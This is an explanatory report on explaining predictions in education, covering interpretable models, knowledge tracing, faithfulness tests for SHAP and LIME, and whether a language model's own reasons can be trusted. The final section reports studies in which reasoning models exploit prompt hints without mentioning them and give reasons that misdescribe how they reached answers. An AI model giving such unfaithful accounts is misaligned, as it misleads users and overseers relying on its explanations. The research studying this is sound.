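The student's versions leave out most of the numbers, which is usually sensible. Few students could use a figure like 18.5 points, and the decimal makes it look too precise for a number that depends on the choice of comparison. But "a little more because of your quiz marks" doesn't mention the comparison, so the teacher's version should. A teacher who knows that the comparison is with the average student can work out that the shares would be different if it were with a student who has no problems.

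The counterfactual is the most useful message for a student who wants to know what would have made a difference, and it is the easiest to misread. "We would not have flagged you if your attendance had been good" describes the model, but a worried student will probably take it as a promise that she will pass if she attends. The college could add that poor attendance is a warning sign and that it doesn't know how much attending more would help. It should also tell her that about a third of past students with her record passed, since only the message about similar cases includes that.

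## Can a model be built so that no separate explanation is needed?

All five messages about the college's flagged student left something out. The college could have avoided this by showing her its table of four rates and the 50% line, because an interpretable model needs no separate explanation. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) argues that institutions should use interpretable models for high-stakes decisions instead of trying to explain complicated ones.

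### Rudin's argument

If an explanation matched a complicated model in every case, it could replace the model. A simpler explanation must therefore be wrong in some cases. If it agrees with the model on 90% of people, one person in ten gets a false explanation and has no way of knowing it.

Complicated models also cause problems that explanations don't fix. COMPAS uses more than 130 items of information. If people enter 1% of these items incorrectly, about 73% of defendants will have at least one error in their file. Judges also have to combine the score with facts it leaves out, including the seriousness of the current crime, and Rudin suspects that many judges don't know the score omits this. Similarly, a teacher who hears that a flagged student has been in hospital can't easily adjust the student's score without knowing what went into it.

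The usual defence of complicated models is that they are more accurate. Rudin calls this a myth for records with meaningful features, such as age or attendance. When she worked on predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid, the methods differed by at most 1% on the same data. Being able to read the models helped the team find mistakes in the data, and correcting those improved the predictions much more. For defendants in Broward County, Florida, three rules predict a new arrest within two years about as accurately as COMPAS:

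1. If the person is 18 to 20 and male, predict an arrest.
2. Otherwise, if the person is 21 to 23 and has two or three previous offences, predict an arrest.
3. Otherwise, if the person has more than three previous offences, predict an arrest.

For everyone else, the prediction is no arrest. COMPAS is a weak comparison, though. Rudin notes that experts designed it without machine learning, and that it would probably be interpretable if the company published it. So the comparison mainly shows that courts gained no accuracy by accepting a secret model. Her stronger evidence is that standard learning methods also predict reoffending about as well as simple ones.

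Rudin suggests banning black boxes from certain high-stakes decisions whenever an interpretable model performs equally well. A milder proposal would require organisations that introduce a black box to report how accurate interpretable models are at the same task. A school district could put this requirement in its contracts without waiting for a new law.

The main reply is that some tasks have no accurate simple model. To grade an essay with a simple formula, a program first has to turn the text into meaningful features. It can count words, spelling mistakes and uses of "therefore", and the formula can give points for each. But if someone swaps "rise" and "fall" throughout an economics essay, the argument becomes wrong while those counts stay the same, so no formula based on them can give the two versions different marks. Rudin accepts that deep learning has major advantages for images, though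 she thinks developers can still make such models partly interpretable.

### Ways to keep a model readable

To find a short rule list, a program can search for the one that minimises

share of past cases it gets wrong + λ × number of rules

If λ is 0.01, an extra rule is worth including only if it cuts the error rate by at least one percentage point. The number of possible lists is enormous, but the program that produced the three rules above found the best one in under a minute.

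A point score is just as easy to use. One of Rudin's examples predicts whether someone will be arrested within three years of release. It gives one point each for at least two prior arrests, at least five prior arrests, a prior arrest under a local ordinance, and being 18 to 24 at release, and subtracts a point for being 40 or over. A 22-year-old with three prior arrests, none under a local ordinance, gets 2 points, which means a predicted risk of 73.1%.

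An additive model replaces fixed points with a curve for each feature. The curve for attendance might show that risk hardly changes as attendance falls from 100% to 90%, climbs steeply as it falls to 70%, and then levels off. Anyone can work out a score by reading one value from each curve and adding them up. Caruana and colleagues used such models to study pneumonia, and the odd result for asthma was visible in them. Separate curves miss the effects of combinations, such as the 44 extra points for the college's students with both problems, so developers often add charts for a few pairs of features. The college would need only one such chart, but a model with 40 features could need hundreds.

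Concept bottleneck models, which Pang Wei Koh and colleagues introduced in 2020, first estimate named concepts and then use only those estimates to make a decision. One such model graded arthritis from a knee X-ray by first estimating features such as bone spurs. A model that marks essays could similarly score thesis, evidence and organisation out of 5 and count evidence twice. An essay with scores of 4, 2 and 3 would get 11 out of 20. If a teacher thinks the evidence deserves a 4, they can change that score, and the mark becomes 15. But a neural network usually produces the concept scores, so the student still can't see how the text led to a 2. Researchers have also found that these scores can carry information unrelated to their names, so "evidence" might partly measure length.

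InterpretCC, by Vinitra Swamy and colleagues, uses one neural network to select a few features for each student and another to predict from those alone. A teacher might learn that a prediction used only quiz marks and regularity of study, but not how the second network combined them. The first network takes in all the features, so a feature it leaves out could still have affected which ones it selected.

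### Four numbers for each skill

Knowledge tracing is a good test of Rudin's claim, because researchers have compared an interpretable method with neural networks for about ten years. Bayesian knowledge tracing (BKT), which Albert Corbett and John Anderson developed in the 1990s, assumes that a student either has or has not mastered a skill. It uses four parameters for each skill. These are invented values for adding fractions:

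- **Start:** 40% of students have mastered the skill before the first exercise.
- **Learn:** A student who has not mastered it has a 10% chance of doing so after each exercise.
- **Guess:** A student who has not mastered it still answers correctly 20% of the time.
- **Slip:** A student who has mastered it still answers wrongly 10% of the time.

A student gets the first exercise right. Of 100 such students, 40 have mastered the skill, and 36 of them answer correctly. The other 60 have not, and 12 of them guess correctly. So 36 of the 48 correct answers, or 75%, come from students who have mastered the skill. A tenth of the remaining 25% then learn the skill, so the estimate becomes 77.5%.

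In general, if m is the current estimate, s is slip, g is guess and t is learn, the program first calculates

q = m(1 − s) / [m(1 − s) + (1 − m)g] after a right answer

q = ms / [ms + (1 − m)(1 − g)] after a wrong answer

and the new estimate is q + (1 − q)t. If the student gets the second exercise wrong, the estimate falls from 77.5% to 37%. Three right answers from the start would have raised it to 99%, above the 95% at which early tutoring systems commonly let students move on.

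A teacher can check every step of a Bayesian knowledge tracing (BKT) model and question its parameters. For example, a fitted guess rate of 60% on questions with four options would suggest that the wording gives the answer away. But an estimate of a student's mastery of fractions doesn't show what the student misunderstands. *Language Bottleneck Models for Qualitative Knowledge State Modeling* (2025) notes that interpretability in knowledge tracing remains tied to numerical estimates of mastery. BKT also assumes that students never forget, that skills don't affect one another, and that all students are equally likely to have mastered a skill at the start.

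### What the neural version added

In 2015 Chris Piech and colleagues introduced deep knowledge tracing (DKT), which makes none of these assumptions. After each answer, a neural network updates a list of unnamed numbers and uses them to predict how the student would do on every skill. With 50 skills, their network had about 250,000 fitted numbers, compared with 200 for BKT.

Researchers usually compare such models by AUC, the chance that a model scores a randomly chosen right answer higher than a randomly chosen wrong one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is a perfect ranking. On data from ASSISTments, an American mathematics platform, Piech and colleagues reported 0.86 for DKT and 0.67 for BKT.

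Khajah, Lindsey and Mozer (2016), in *How Deep is Knowledge Tracing?*, looked for the source of this advantage. They got 0.73 for plain BKT, which apparently differed from the earlier figure because Piech and colleagues had not calculated the BKT and DKT figures in the same way. They then extended BKT to allow for forgetting, differences in students' general ability, and exercises that belonged together under one skill. Adding only forgetting raised the ASSISTments figure to 0.83. Across four datasets, the fully extended model did about as well as DKT, leading by 0.05 and 0.01 on two and trailing by 0.03 and 0.01 on the others.

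The ASSISTments data also had a fault that favoured DKT. When an exercise involved several skills, the file repeated the student's answer in a separate row for each. *Stable and Faithful Explanations for Knowledge Tracing* (Padi, Morampudi and colleagues, 2026) counts 176,103 such copies among 459,208 rows. DKT takes in all skills as one sequence, so it could often find in the previous row the answer it was supposed to predict. BKT handles each skill separately, so it had much less opportunity to do this. The paper cites earlier work in which removing the copies lowered DKT's AUC from about 0.86 to between 0.73 and 0.75.

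### Results from 2025 and 2026

Plain BKT now clearly trails neural models, but other readable models come closer. Meng, Zhang and Lin (2026), in *One Mastery Threshold Does Not Fit All Knowledge Tracing Models*, included performance factors analysis (PFA), which starts from a base level for each skill and adds a fixed amount for every past right answer and another for every past wrong one. Badran and Preisach (2025), in *Sparse Binary Representation Learning for Knowledge Tracing*, used BKT with forgetting and added skill labels that a neural network had found. Padi and colleagues tried logistic regression, which adds up weighted features, with 13 named features such as the problem's difficulty and the student's past accuracy. These are the AUC figures:

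| Study | Data | BKT | More elaborate alternative | DKT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meng and colleagues | ASSISTments 2009 | 0.567 | 0.709 (PFA) | 0.750 |
| | EdNet, Korean test preparation | 0.571 | 0.623 (PFA) | 0.628 |
| | Australian database course | 0.514 | 0.711 (PFA) | 0.772 |
| | Junyi Academy, Taiwan | 0.508 | 0.672 (PFA) | 0.701 |
| Badran and Preisach | ASSISTments 2009 | 0.692 | 0.733 (BKT with added labels) | 0.710 |
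| | ASSISTments 2017 | 0.608 | 0.676 (BKT with added labels) | 0.681 |
| | Algebra 2005 | 0.763 | 0.766 (BKT with added labels) | 0.820 |
| | Riiid 2020 | 0.622 | 0.717 (BKT with added labels) | 0.650 |
| Padi and colleagues | ASSISTments 2009 | – | 0.754 (logistic regression) | 0.720 |
| | ASSISTments 2012 | – | 0.756 (logistic regression) | 0.700 |

The two BKT figures for ASSISTments 2009 differ by 0.125, which is more than most of the gaps between models. The studies prepared the data differently and used different versions of BKT, so a model's large lead over BKT may partly reflect how BKT was set up.

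Logistic regression beat DKT because it had more information. Padi and colleagues also tested XGBoost, which combines hundreds of decision trees and is too complex to read. When they limited XGBoost to the information that DKT receives, the two models scored within 0.003 of each other on both datasets. With all 13 features, XGBoost beat logistic regression by 0.032 and 0.021, which is a fairer measure of how much performance was lost here by using a readable model. One feature was the time the student took over the current answer, which a platform can't know in advance. Leaving it out lowered XGBoost's score by only about 0.01, so logistic regression would probably still beat DKT without it.

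The labels in Badran and Preisach's study improved BKT on every dataset, but they have no names, so telling a student that she is weak in label 17 does not help her. *Extending Deep Knowledge Tracing* (2019) made the same objection to the skills that Khajah and colleagues' program found.

*DIKT* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) keeps named skills inside a neural network. If an exercise needs two skills and the student has a 90% chance of managing one and a 50% chance of managing the other, the model multiplies these to get a 45% chance of managing the exercise, and a teacher can see which skill is the problem. The model reached AUCs of 0.827, 0.793 and 0.849 on three datasets, compared with 0.756, 0.718 and 0.815 for DKT. Replacing the multiplication with an ordinary network lowered all three figures, so the readable step did not reduce accuracy. But nobody can follow how the network estimates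 each skill from past answers.

A much larger model doesn't necessarily predict better. Bhattacharyya, Mitton and colleagues (2026) found in *Faster, Cheaper, More Accurate* that small tracing models predicted 72% to 73% of answers correctly, while general language models without further training predicted at most 66.5%. Most of the researchers work for a learning platform. The language models they tested were also small for language models and are now old, so the result may not hold for current ones.

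Part of the neural models' advantage comes when a student starts a new skill, according to a 2021 study cited in *A Case Study Reexamining the Cold-Start Problem in Knowledge Tracing Models* (Zhang, Baker and colleagues, 2026). BKT makes the same first prediction for every student, while DKT can use the student's record on other skills. A readable model could use that record too, as Padi and colleagues' regression did with each student's overall accuracy.

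### When a student may move on

BKT estimates whether a student has mastered a skill, whereas DKT predicts whether the student's next answer will be right. For example, with the invented parameters for fractions, a student with a 95% chance of mastery has an 86.5% chance of answering correctly. That chance can't exceed 90% for any student, because students sometimes slip on skills they have mastered.

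Meng and colleagues applied an 80% cutoff to both models on the ASSISTments data. With BKT, 88.9% of student-skill records reached the cutoff, but with DKT only 11.3% did. A platform that switched from BKT to DKT, the more accurate model, and kept the same cutoff would therefore hold most students back. But BKT's estimates did little to identify who was ready, since raising its cutoff from 50% to 80% changed students' later success rate by at most half a percentage point.

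Khalid, Deriyeva and Paaßen (2025), in *Does Interpretability of Knowledge Tracing Models Support Teacher Decision Making?*, used knowledge tracing models to choose tasks for simulated students. BKT and DKT predicted answers about equally well, but students typically reached mastery after 6 tasks with BKT or PFA and 14 with DKT. DKT also ended the teaching too early in 24% of cases, and in most cases it never classified the student as ready.

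The advantage disappeared when 12 university teachers chose the tasks. Simulated students then typically needed 8 tasks with BKT and 7 with either PFA or DKT. The teachers rated the interpretable models as easier to use and trusted them more, but they stopped too early in 16% of cases with BKT and only 3% with DKT. BKT's graph tended to overestimate mastery, and the teachers may have relied on it too much. The study is too small and artificial to settle what happens in classrooms, but it gives reason not to assume that a readable model leads to better decisions.

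### Showing students the estimate

An open learner model shows students what the system estimates they know, often as a bar for each skill. Some also let students dispute the estimates. Mr Collins, a 1990s program for learners of Portuguese, displayed its confidence in a student's knowledge beside the student's own confidence. If the two differed, the student could ask to see the program's evidence or take a short test.

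The student whose estimate for fractions fell to 37% might say that she had misread the question. The program could settle the dispute in minutes by offering her two more exercises. If she got both right, the estimate would rise to 94%. Letting her change the figure directly would be quicker, but some students would raise it to avoid practice, and others would lower it because they lacked confidence.

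DKT only predicts answers and does not estimate mastery, so its users need a separate method, such as Kim and colleagues' counterfactuals, to explain its predictions. *DeepTutor* (2026) observes that tutors built on large language models often put less emphasis on explicit learner models, so they may give students even less to inspect.

### Where simplicity costs accuracy

When the data are named facts, such as attendance, grades or previous arrests, using a model that people can read usually sacrifices little accuracy. Most early-warning systems use data of this kind, so a college that buys an unreadable model should ask how well a point score or an additive model performs on the same records.

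For sequences of answers, how much accuracy a simple model loses depends on the model and the amount of data. Plain BKT can lose a lot, while PFA trailed DKT by only 0.005 to 0.061 in Meng and colleagues' tests. Khalid and colleagues cite a 2020 comparison in which logistic models such as PFA were the most accurate on small datasets and DKT on large ones. A single school using its own records may therefore lose no accuracy by choosing the readable model.

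A model that needs no separate explanation is hardest to build for essays, speech and images. Khajah and colleagues point out that people already understand the inputs to knowledge tracing, whereas a program working on speech or images has to discover useful features. Concept scores can make the last step of marking an essay understandable, but a complex model is still needed to produce those scores from the text.

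### A readable model can rest on a bad reason

Rudin's three rules predict an arrest for a 19-year-old man with no previous offences, but not for a 19-year-old woman with three. Anyone reading the rules can see that the difference is due to sex. Using sex may make the predictions more accurate, but that doesn't make it fair to hold a defendant's sex against them. Rudin also mentions a 1928 parole score that counted being a "recent immigrant" against applicants, which its users could see and evidently accepted.

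Developers can delete a feature such as sex from a readable model and measure the effect on accuracy. Rudin lists sex as optional in a three-rule model. But other features can stand in for a deleted one, as neighbourhood can for race.

Even BKT can treat students unfairly. Suppose a platform bases its starting estimate that a pupil knows fractions on how earlier pupils at the same school did, which gives 60% at one school and 20% at another. With the other parameters the same and a cutoff of 95%, a pupil at the first school can move on after two right answers, while a pupil at the second needs three. Both can check the arithmetic, but the second has to do an extra exercise because of other children's results.

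## Do explanations made afterwards describe what the model did?

A student who gets a post-hoc explanation of a neural network can't check it the way she could check a readable model's arithmetic. Researchers instead test whether the network behaves as the explanation implies, which they can do without understanding how the network works.

### Testing an explanation against the model

A widely used test removes the features that an explanation ranks highest, usually by replacing their values with averages, and measures how much the output changes. If the explanation is faithful, removing these features should change the output more than removing random ones. For the college's student with both problems, replacing her quiz marks with the average lowers the score from 68% to 38%, while doing the same with her attendance lowers it to 44%. Quiz marks therefore matter more, which matches the rankings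 from both SHAP and LIME. But SHAP gave quiz marks 24.5 points and LIME gave them 45.3, and this test can't show which number is better because it checks only the ranking.

Balfaqih and Arief (2026), in *A Reliability Study of Explainable AI for Freight Mode Classification*, ran this test on models that predict whether medical supplies travel by air or by truck or ship. Removing the five features that SHAP ranked highest changed the predicted probability by 18.3 percentage points on average. Removing LIME's top five changed it by 16.3 points, and removing five random features changed it by 4.7. Both methods had therefore found features the models relied on.

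The test can create impossible cases. Most of the freight features were yes/no facts, such as whether the destination was Zambia, so replacing one with its average would describe a shipment going partly to Zambia. Balfaqih and Arief got similar results when they filled the gaps with values from real shipments instead, though some combinations may still have been unrealistic. The survey *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025) describes removal tests as severely limited measures of faithfulness. Sara Hooker and colleagues proposed retraining the model without the removed features and comparing its accuracy. This avoids impossible cases, but the retrained model may have learned to rely on other features, so the test no longer examines the original model.

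Another test is to replace the model's fitted numbers with random ones. If the explanation stays the same, it can't be describing what the model learned. In 2018 Julius Adebayo and colleagues tried this on image classifiers with saliency methods, which highlight the parts of an input that supposedly mattered most. Some popular methods highlighted almost the same pixels before and after. The test is good at exposing bad methods, but passing it shows only that a method's explanations depend on the model in some way.

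Researchers can also test an explanation method on invented data that follows a rule they chose. The college could invent records in which attendance alone decides who fails, fit a model to them, and check whether attendance appears in the explanation. The right answer is known, provided that the model learned the rule and not a stand-in for it. But recovering a simple invented rule is weak evidence that a method would work on a real model, where nobody knows the rule.

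*Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) argues that an explanation can pass one test of faithfulness and fail another because the tests check different claims. One account of faithfulness requires the model's internal computation to run through the explanation, while another requires the score to fall when someone removes what the explanation names. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) compared SHAP values for 116 features inside a language model with the effects of altering those features. The values correlated with the size of the effects at about 0.26 to 0.28, but had no detectable relation to their direction. An explanation like that gives a rough idea of which features matter, but a student couldn't use it to work out whether more of something would help or hurt.

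Results also vary with the data. In *Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set* (2026), SHAP scored 0.63 for faithfulness on Californian house prices and 0.29 on wine quality, while LIME scored 0.71 and 0.31. Random explanations would score about 0. A supplier's test results on other data are therefore a poor guide to how well the same method would explain a school's model.

### Five methods applied to the same student models

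*Evaluating the Explainers* (Swamy, Krco and colleagues, 2022) compared explanation methods on five online courses from the Swiss university EPFL. After excluding students who dropped out early, the researchers had records of how 19,805 students watched videos and attempted quizzes. They trained a neural network for each course to predict who would pass from 42 weekly features, such as how long students waited before watching a new lecture.

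They then explained the predictions for 100 students per course, half of whom had passed. They used LIME, two versions of SHAP, DiCE, and the contrastive explanation method (CEM), which looks for what must be absent from a case for the prediction to stay the same. To compare the explanations, they converted them all into importance scores between 0 and 1.

The scores clustered by method rather than by course. LIME's scores for one course were closer to its scores for the other courses than to SHAP's scores for the same course. The two versions of SHAP nearly matched, as they should, and DiCE was fairly close to them, but LIME and CEM gave quite different results. On a ten-week course in digital signal processing, LIME scored only the second half as important, while CEM also scored behaviour in week 1 as important. The choice of method could therefore have changed when an instructor decided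 to step in.

Some of this disagreement comes from how the methods work. By default, LIME keeps only ten features, and the model for a ten-week course had 420 inputs, so LIME was bound to leave out much of what SHAP included. DiCE and CEM are also designed to answer different questions, so a feature can matter in one explanation and not in the other. The study is good evidence that the methods are not interchangeable, but it doesn't show which of them misdescribed the models.

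Swamy and colleagues also checked the explanations against the signal-processing syllabus, in which week 5 builds on weeks 3 and 4, and week 9 builds on weeks 5 and 6. They trained new models to predict students' assignment results in weeks 5 and 9, and expected the explanations to give weight to the earlier weeks. For week 5, LIME, SHAP and CEM all gave some weight to week 4. For week 9, LIME missed the earlier weeks, and SHAP and CEM gave them only a little weight. This tests plausibility more than faithfulness. As Swamy and colleagues acknowledge, the networks may never have used the earlier weeks, in which case an explanation that left them out would have been correct.

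### Teachers often preferred the wrong explanation

A follow-up, *Trusting the Explainers* (Swamy, Du and colleagues, 2022), applied LIME and SHAP to nine courses and again found that the two picked out very different features. The researchers then interviewed 26 university teachers of technical subjects, the first five as a pilot. The other 21 each looked at two courses. For each course, they saw three unlabelled charts of important features and chose the one they trusted most. Two charts came from LIME and SHAP. The researchers had deliberately made the third wrong by presenting signs of passing as signs of failing.

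These are the teachers' choices, worked out from the published percentages:

| Course | SHAP | LIME | Deliberately wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Programming, partly taught in class** | 8 | 1 | 1 |
| **Programming, online** | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| **Numerical analysis** | 6 | 0 | 5 |
| **Geomatics** | 0 | 9 | 2 |

The teachers chose the wrong chart 12 times out of 42, and random picks would have chosen it 14 times on average. Only three of the 21 teachers chose the same method for both courses. Swamy and colleagues suggest that teachers trusted whichever chart fitted their existing beliefs. This can't be the whole reason, though, because the features teachers had named beforehand matched their chosen chart only about a quarter of the time.

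The study was small, and the charts showed averages for courses that the teachers had not taught. The teachers might do better with a chart about a student they know. Still, a school shouldn't treat a teacher's approval as evidence that an explanation is faithful. It also shouldn't rely on the finding that 18 of the 21 teachers could suggest improvements to a course after seeing results from these methods, because an inaccurate chart can also prompt suggestions.

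### How data scientists choose between explanations

*The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (Krishna, Han and colleagues, 2022) reports interviews with 25 data scientists at American companies, 21 of whom said they had often seen explanation methods disagree about the same prediction. They worried less about the exact numbers than about which features ranked highest, in what order, and whether each one raised or lowered the prediction. One had seen bankruptcy count towards refusing a loan in one explanation and against refusing it in another.

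Krishna and colleagues compared six explanation methods on defendants' records, loan applications, news articles and photographs. On a neural network trained to predict COMPAS scores from seven features, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods ranked the features in partly opposite orders for some defendants. Disagreement was generally worse on the news articles, where each word was a feature. But LIME and SHAP largely agreed on photographs divided into large segments, with a rank correlation of about 0.90. *Feature Importance Depends on Properties of the Data* (2025) reports that LIME and SHAP shared six of their top ten features on German loan data.

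In a separate survey, Krishna and colleagues showed 25 researchers and data scientists pairs of explanations for the same COMPAS prediction and asked which they would rely on. When the explanations disagreed, a third of the reasons they gave concerned the method's reputation, such as its theory or how new it was. Another 32% were that one explanation better fitted their intuition. Jacovi and Goldberg criticise this confusion of plausibility with faithfulness, which here came from people with technical training.

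Fourteen of the participants had met such conflicts in their own work. Seven of them relied on personal rules of thumb, five had no way of deciding, and only two tried to measure which explanation was more faithful. A school that hires a consultant to explain its early-warning system could easily get an explanation from whichever method the consultant prefers.

### Compared with whom?

Explanations of the same prediction can also differ without either being wrong. SHAP's shares depend on a reference score that somebody has to choose. Suppose the college compares its flagged student with a student who has neither problem and scores 4%. If attendance becomes poor first, the score rises by 4 points to 8%, and poor quiz marks then add 60. In the opposite order, the quiz marks add 16 and attendance adds 48. Attendance therefore gets (4 + 48) / 2 = 26 points and quiz marks get (60 + 16) / 2 = 38.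 Other comparisons give other shares:

| The student is compared with | Reference score | Attendance | Quiz marks |
|---|---|---|---|
| **The average student** | 25% | 18.5 | 24.5 |
| **A student with neither problem** | 4% | 26 | 38 |
| **A student with only poor quiz marks** | 20% | 48 | 0 |
| **A student with only poor attendance** | 8% | 0 | 60 |

All four rows correctly describe the same student and model. The top row shows why the student's score is above average, and the second shows how much the student's two problems added together and how to divide that amount between them. The third would suit a student who wants to know why a friend with equally poor quiz marks was not flagged. But a college that wanted to blame attendance could also choose the third row and truthfully report that attendance explained the entire gap.

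*GRANITE* (2026) traces disagreement between explanations to how a method fills in missing features and how it credits features that work in combination. It then looks for groups of cases in which the explanations agree. At the college, splitting students by their quiz marks would be enough, because only attendance would vary within each group and there would be no credit to divide between features.

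### What a feature's share cannot reveal

People often read a positive share as meaning that more of the feature would raise the score. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved that this inference can fail badly. An invented case shows why. A student's attendance is 70%, and it is the only feature in the model:

- In model A, the predicted risk falls from 45% to 35% as attendance rises from 65% to 75%.
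- In model B, the risk rises from 35% to 45% over the same range.

Both models give this student a risk of 40%. Outside that range, their predictions can differ as long as the average risk is 25% in both. SHAP then gives attendance 40 − 25 = 15 points in both models. Better attendance would lower the student's predicted risk in one model and raise it in the other, but she can't tell from the 15 points which model produced her prediction.

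The theorem extends this to many features. It covers methods with two properties, both of which SHAP has:

1. The shares add up to the difference between the prediction and the average prediction for the reference cases.
2. If the model only adds up separate effects, each feature's share depends on its own effect alone.

Bilodeau and colleagues also assume that the feature can take many values, that some reference cases lie outside the range of interest, and that the model could have a wide variety of shapes, as neural networks can. Under these assumptions, for any share and any behaviour near the person's value, some possible model has both. So if someone uses only the share to decide whether a feature raises or lowers the score, their guaranteed success rates for models where it raises the score and models where it lowers it can't add up to more than 100%, a total that tossing a coin also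 achieves, with 50% for each.

This result concerns the worst case, and the methods might work better on real networks. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore trained networks on eight standard datasets and checked the inferences by changing one feature at a time. SHAP did little better than guessing in almost all the experiments. LIME and other methods that use only inputs close to the case being explained sometimes did much better on tabular data, but none was reliable on images.

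The theorem doesn't cover the college's model, whose features take only two values, and it doesn't apply when the possible models are simple enough. For example, if a model only adds up points in proportion to each feature, SHAP correctly shows which way each feature pushes the score. The theorem also doesn't rule out querying the model directly. The student with 70% attendance could ask the college to run her record again with 72% and 75%, which would distinguish model A from model B.

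Querying the model directly takes many runs when many features may change together. Bilodeau and colleagues calculate that it would take about 20,000 runs to check whether a model responds to small changes in ten pixels, if the check must detect a response over 90% of the time. Even this figure assumes a limit on how sharply the model's output can change. Checking a few realistic changes for one student takes far fewer runs.

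The theorem is about what someone can infer from a share. It does not show that disagreement between methods is unavoidable, although Sarpong and Commey cite it for that in a survey of these methods. All the methods could agree on the 15 points and still leave the student guessing.

### Asking a narrower question

Sarpong and Commey's survey, *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), makes a better case for keeping the methods. It argues that asking which of two explanations is correct is usually a badly posed question, because each method defines importance differently. It recommends that researchers state the reference point and other assumptions along with the shares, and offers a ten-item checklist for doing so. On this view, the college's four sets of numbers don't conflict, since each is correct for its own comparison. But the argument doesn't justify using a method that highlights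 the same pixels after someone has scrambled the model.

Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, count an explanation as informative only if it narrows down how the model might treat other cases, beyond what the prediction already reveals. By this standard, SHAP is informative for decision trees with few levels but not for trees of unlimited depth. Counterfactuals are not informative for smooth models in general, but they are when there is a limit on how sharply the output can change. For example, a student may learn that a quiz average of 60% would have prevented a flag, but without such a limit she can't conclude that 61% would have prevented it too.

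These results support Rudin's preference for simple models, but they also suggest that institutions using complex ones could report how stable the model is along with the explanation. For example, the college could test every quiz average from 60% to 100% and tell the student whether any would still lead to a flag. Günther and colleagues also accept that uninformative explanations may do little harm when developers use them to explore data or find faults. A developer who suspects that a marking program rewards a stock phrase can check by deleting the phrase and marking the essay again.

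A faithful explanation of this year's model may not fit next year's, after retraining. Balfaqih and Arief retrained their freight models on different samples of the same records and compared the top five features each time. They measured overlap as the number of features on both lists divided by the number on either. Overlap averaged 0.80 for one model built from decision trees and 0.38 for one neural network. Between different kinds of model it averaged 0.44, which is about three shared features out of five. The models' accuracy differed by less than four percentage points.

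*Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) found that feature attributions can differ even between models whose predictions match. If a college replaced its model, a student could therefore get the same score as before but a different reason for it. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026) adds that SHAP is sensitive to how developers record a feature and that LIME's results depend partly on its random samples. It also cites work showing that someone can hide a biased model behind harmless-looking explanations.

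A college can check whether an explanation depends on chance by repeating it with new random samples and on several retrained models. If attendance ranks first every time, an adviser has better grounds for raising it with the student. If the top feature keeps changing, the college can still rerun the model on the student's record with better attendance and report how the score changes, as long as it says which version of the model it used.

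## Can a language model's own reasons be trusted?

A teacher who marks essays with a language model can ask it for its reasons directly, without using LIME or SHAP. The model will produce a fluent paragraph about the thesis, the evidence and the structure. That paragraph may describe the essay well but be wrong about how the model arrived at the mark.

### A justification is more output

A language model writes its answer a piece at a time, calculating each piece from all the text so far. If it writes "14 out of 20" and then a justification, the 14 is already part of the text it is continuing, and the justification need not report the calculation that produced the 14. If the teacher replaced the 14 with an 11, the model would probably justify the 11 just as fluently.

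Developers can also make the model write its reasoning before the mark. Reasoning models are language models trained to do this at length. Writing the reasoning first allows it to affect the mark, because the model calculates the mark from all the text so far. But that text also includes the essay, so the model may calculate the mark directly from the essay without using the reasoning.

In 2025 Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic traced how one of the company's Claude models added 36 and 59. Some internal steps estimated the total, while others worked out its last digit. When the researchers asked the model how it had got 95, it described the textbook method of carrying the one.

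Williamson cites a similar warning about marking from Naismith and colleagues, who studied GPT-4's essay ratings. They advised against treating the model's reasons as insight into how it produced the ratings, because the reasons could be rationalisations of ratings that depended on something else. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) adds that a model's explanations can vary from one run to the next. A student who asks twice about the same mark may therefore get two different explanations.

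### How often does the reasoning mention a hint?

Researchers can test a model's written reasoning by adding something to the prompt that might sway the answer, then checking whether it appears in the reasoning. Miles Turpin and colleagues did this in 2023, for example by including a suggested answer in the prompt. The suggestions changed the models' answers but didn't appear in their reasoning.

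Those models are long out of date. In 2025 Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested two reasoning models on multiple-choice questions, with and without a hint. When the hint influenced the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned it 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1's 39%. Reasoning that left the hint out tended to be longer, so longer reasoning should not be taken as more faithful. When training led a model to exploit hints more, its reasoning mentioned them less than 2% of the time. A supplier that trains a marking model only to match human marks likewise rewards only the mark, not the explanation.

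*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) tested the same six kinds of hint on 12 open-weight models, whose trained parameters are public. Each model answered 498 questions without a hint and then with each kind of hint, which pointed to a wrong answer. The models switched to the hinted answer 10,276 times, and their reasoning acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of those cases. Rates for individual models ranged from 39.7% to 89.9%.

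Much of the apparent large rise since 2025 may come from differences between the tests. DeepSeek-R1, which had scored 39%, scored 74.8% in Young's version, probably in part because the hints were more explicit and the definition of acknowledgment was broader. It is fairer to compare models within Young's test, where DeepSeek's newer V3.2-Speciale reached 89.9%, against R1's 74.8%, and Qwen3.5-27B reached 68.3%, against 56.3% for the older QwQ-32B from the same family. The rates seem to have risen in these two families, but two pairs of models are weak evidence of a general trend.

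The rates also depend on who does the counting. Young had Claude Sonnet 4 judge whether the reasoning depended on the hint, and compared this with a keyword search backed by three other models for unclear cases:

| What the hint told the model | Acknowledged, according to Claude | Acknowledged, according to the keyword method |
|---|---|---|
| **It had chosen this answer before** | 35.5% | 68.6% |
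| **A Stanford professor favoured this answer** | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| **A hidden label gave this as the answer** | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| **The automatic grader expected this answer** | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| **Someone had got this answer without permission** | 79.4% | 88.4% |

Reasoning can pass the keyword search and fail Claude's test if it mentions the professor but justifies the answer on other grounds. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models* (2026) also reports that faithfulness varies with where and how a cue appears.

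Students would often see even fewer acknowledgments than these figures suggest. In a rougher keyword count, Young found acknowledgments in about 87.5% of the reasoning but only 28.6% of the final answers. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and 0%. A marking platform that shows only the final comment may therefore leave out the most informative part of the model's output.

### Written steps matter more when the task needs them

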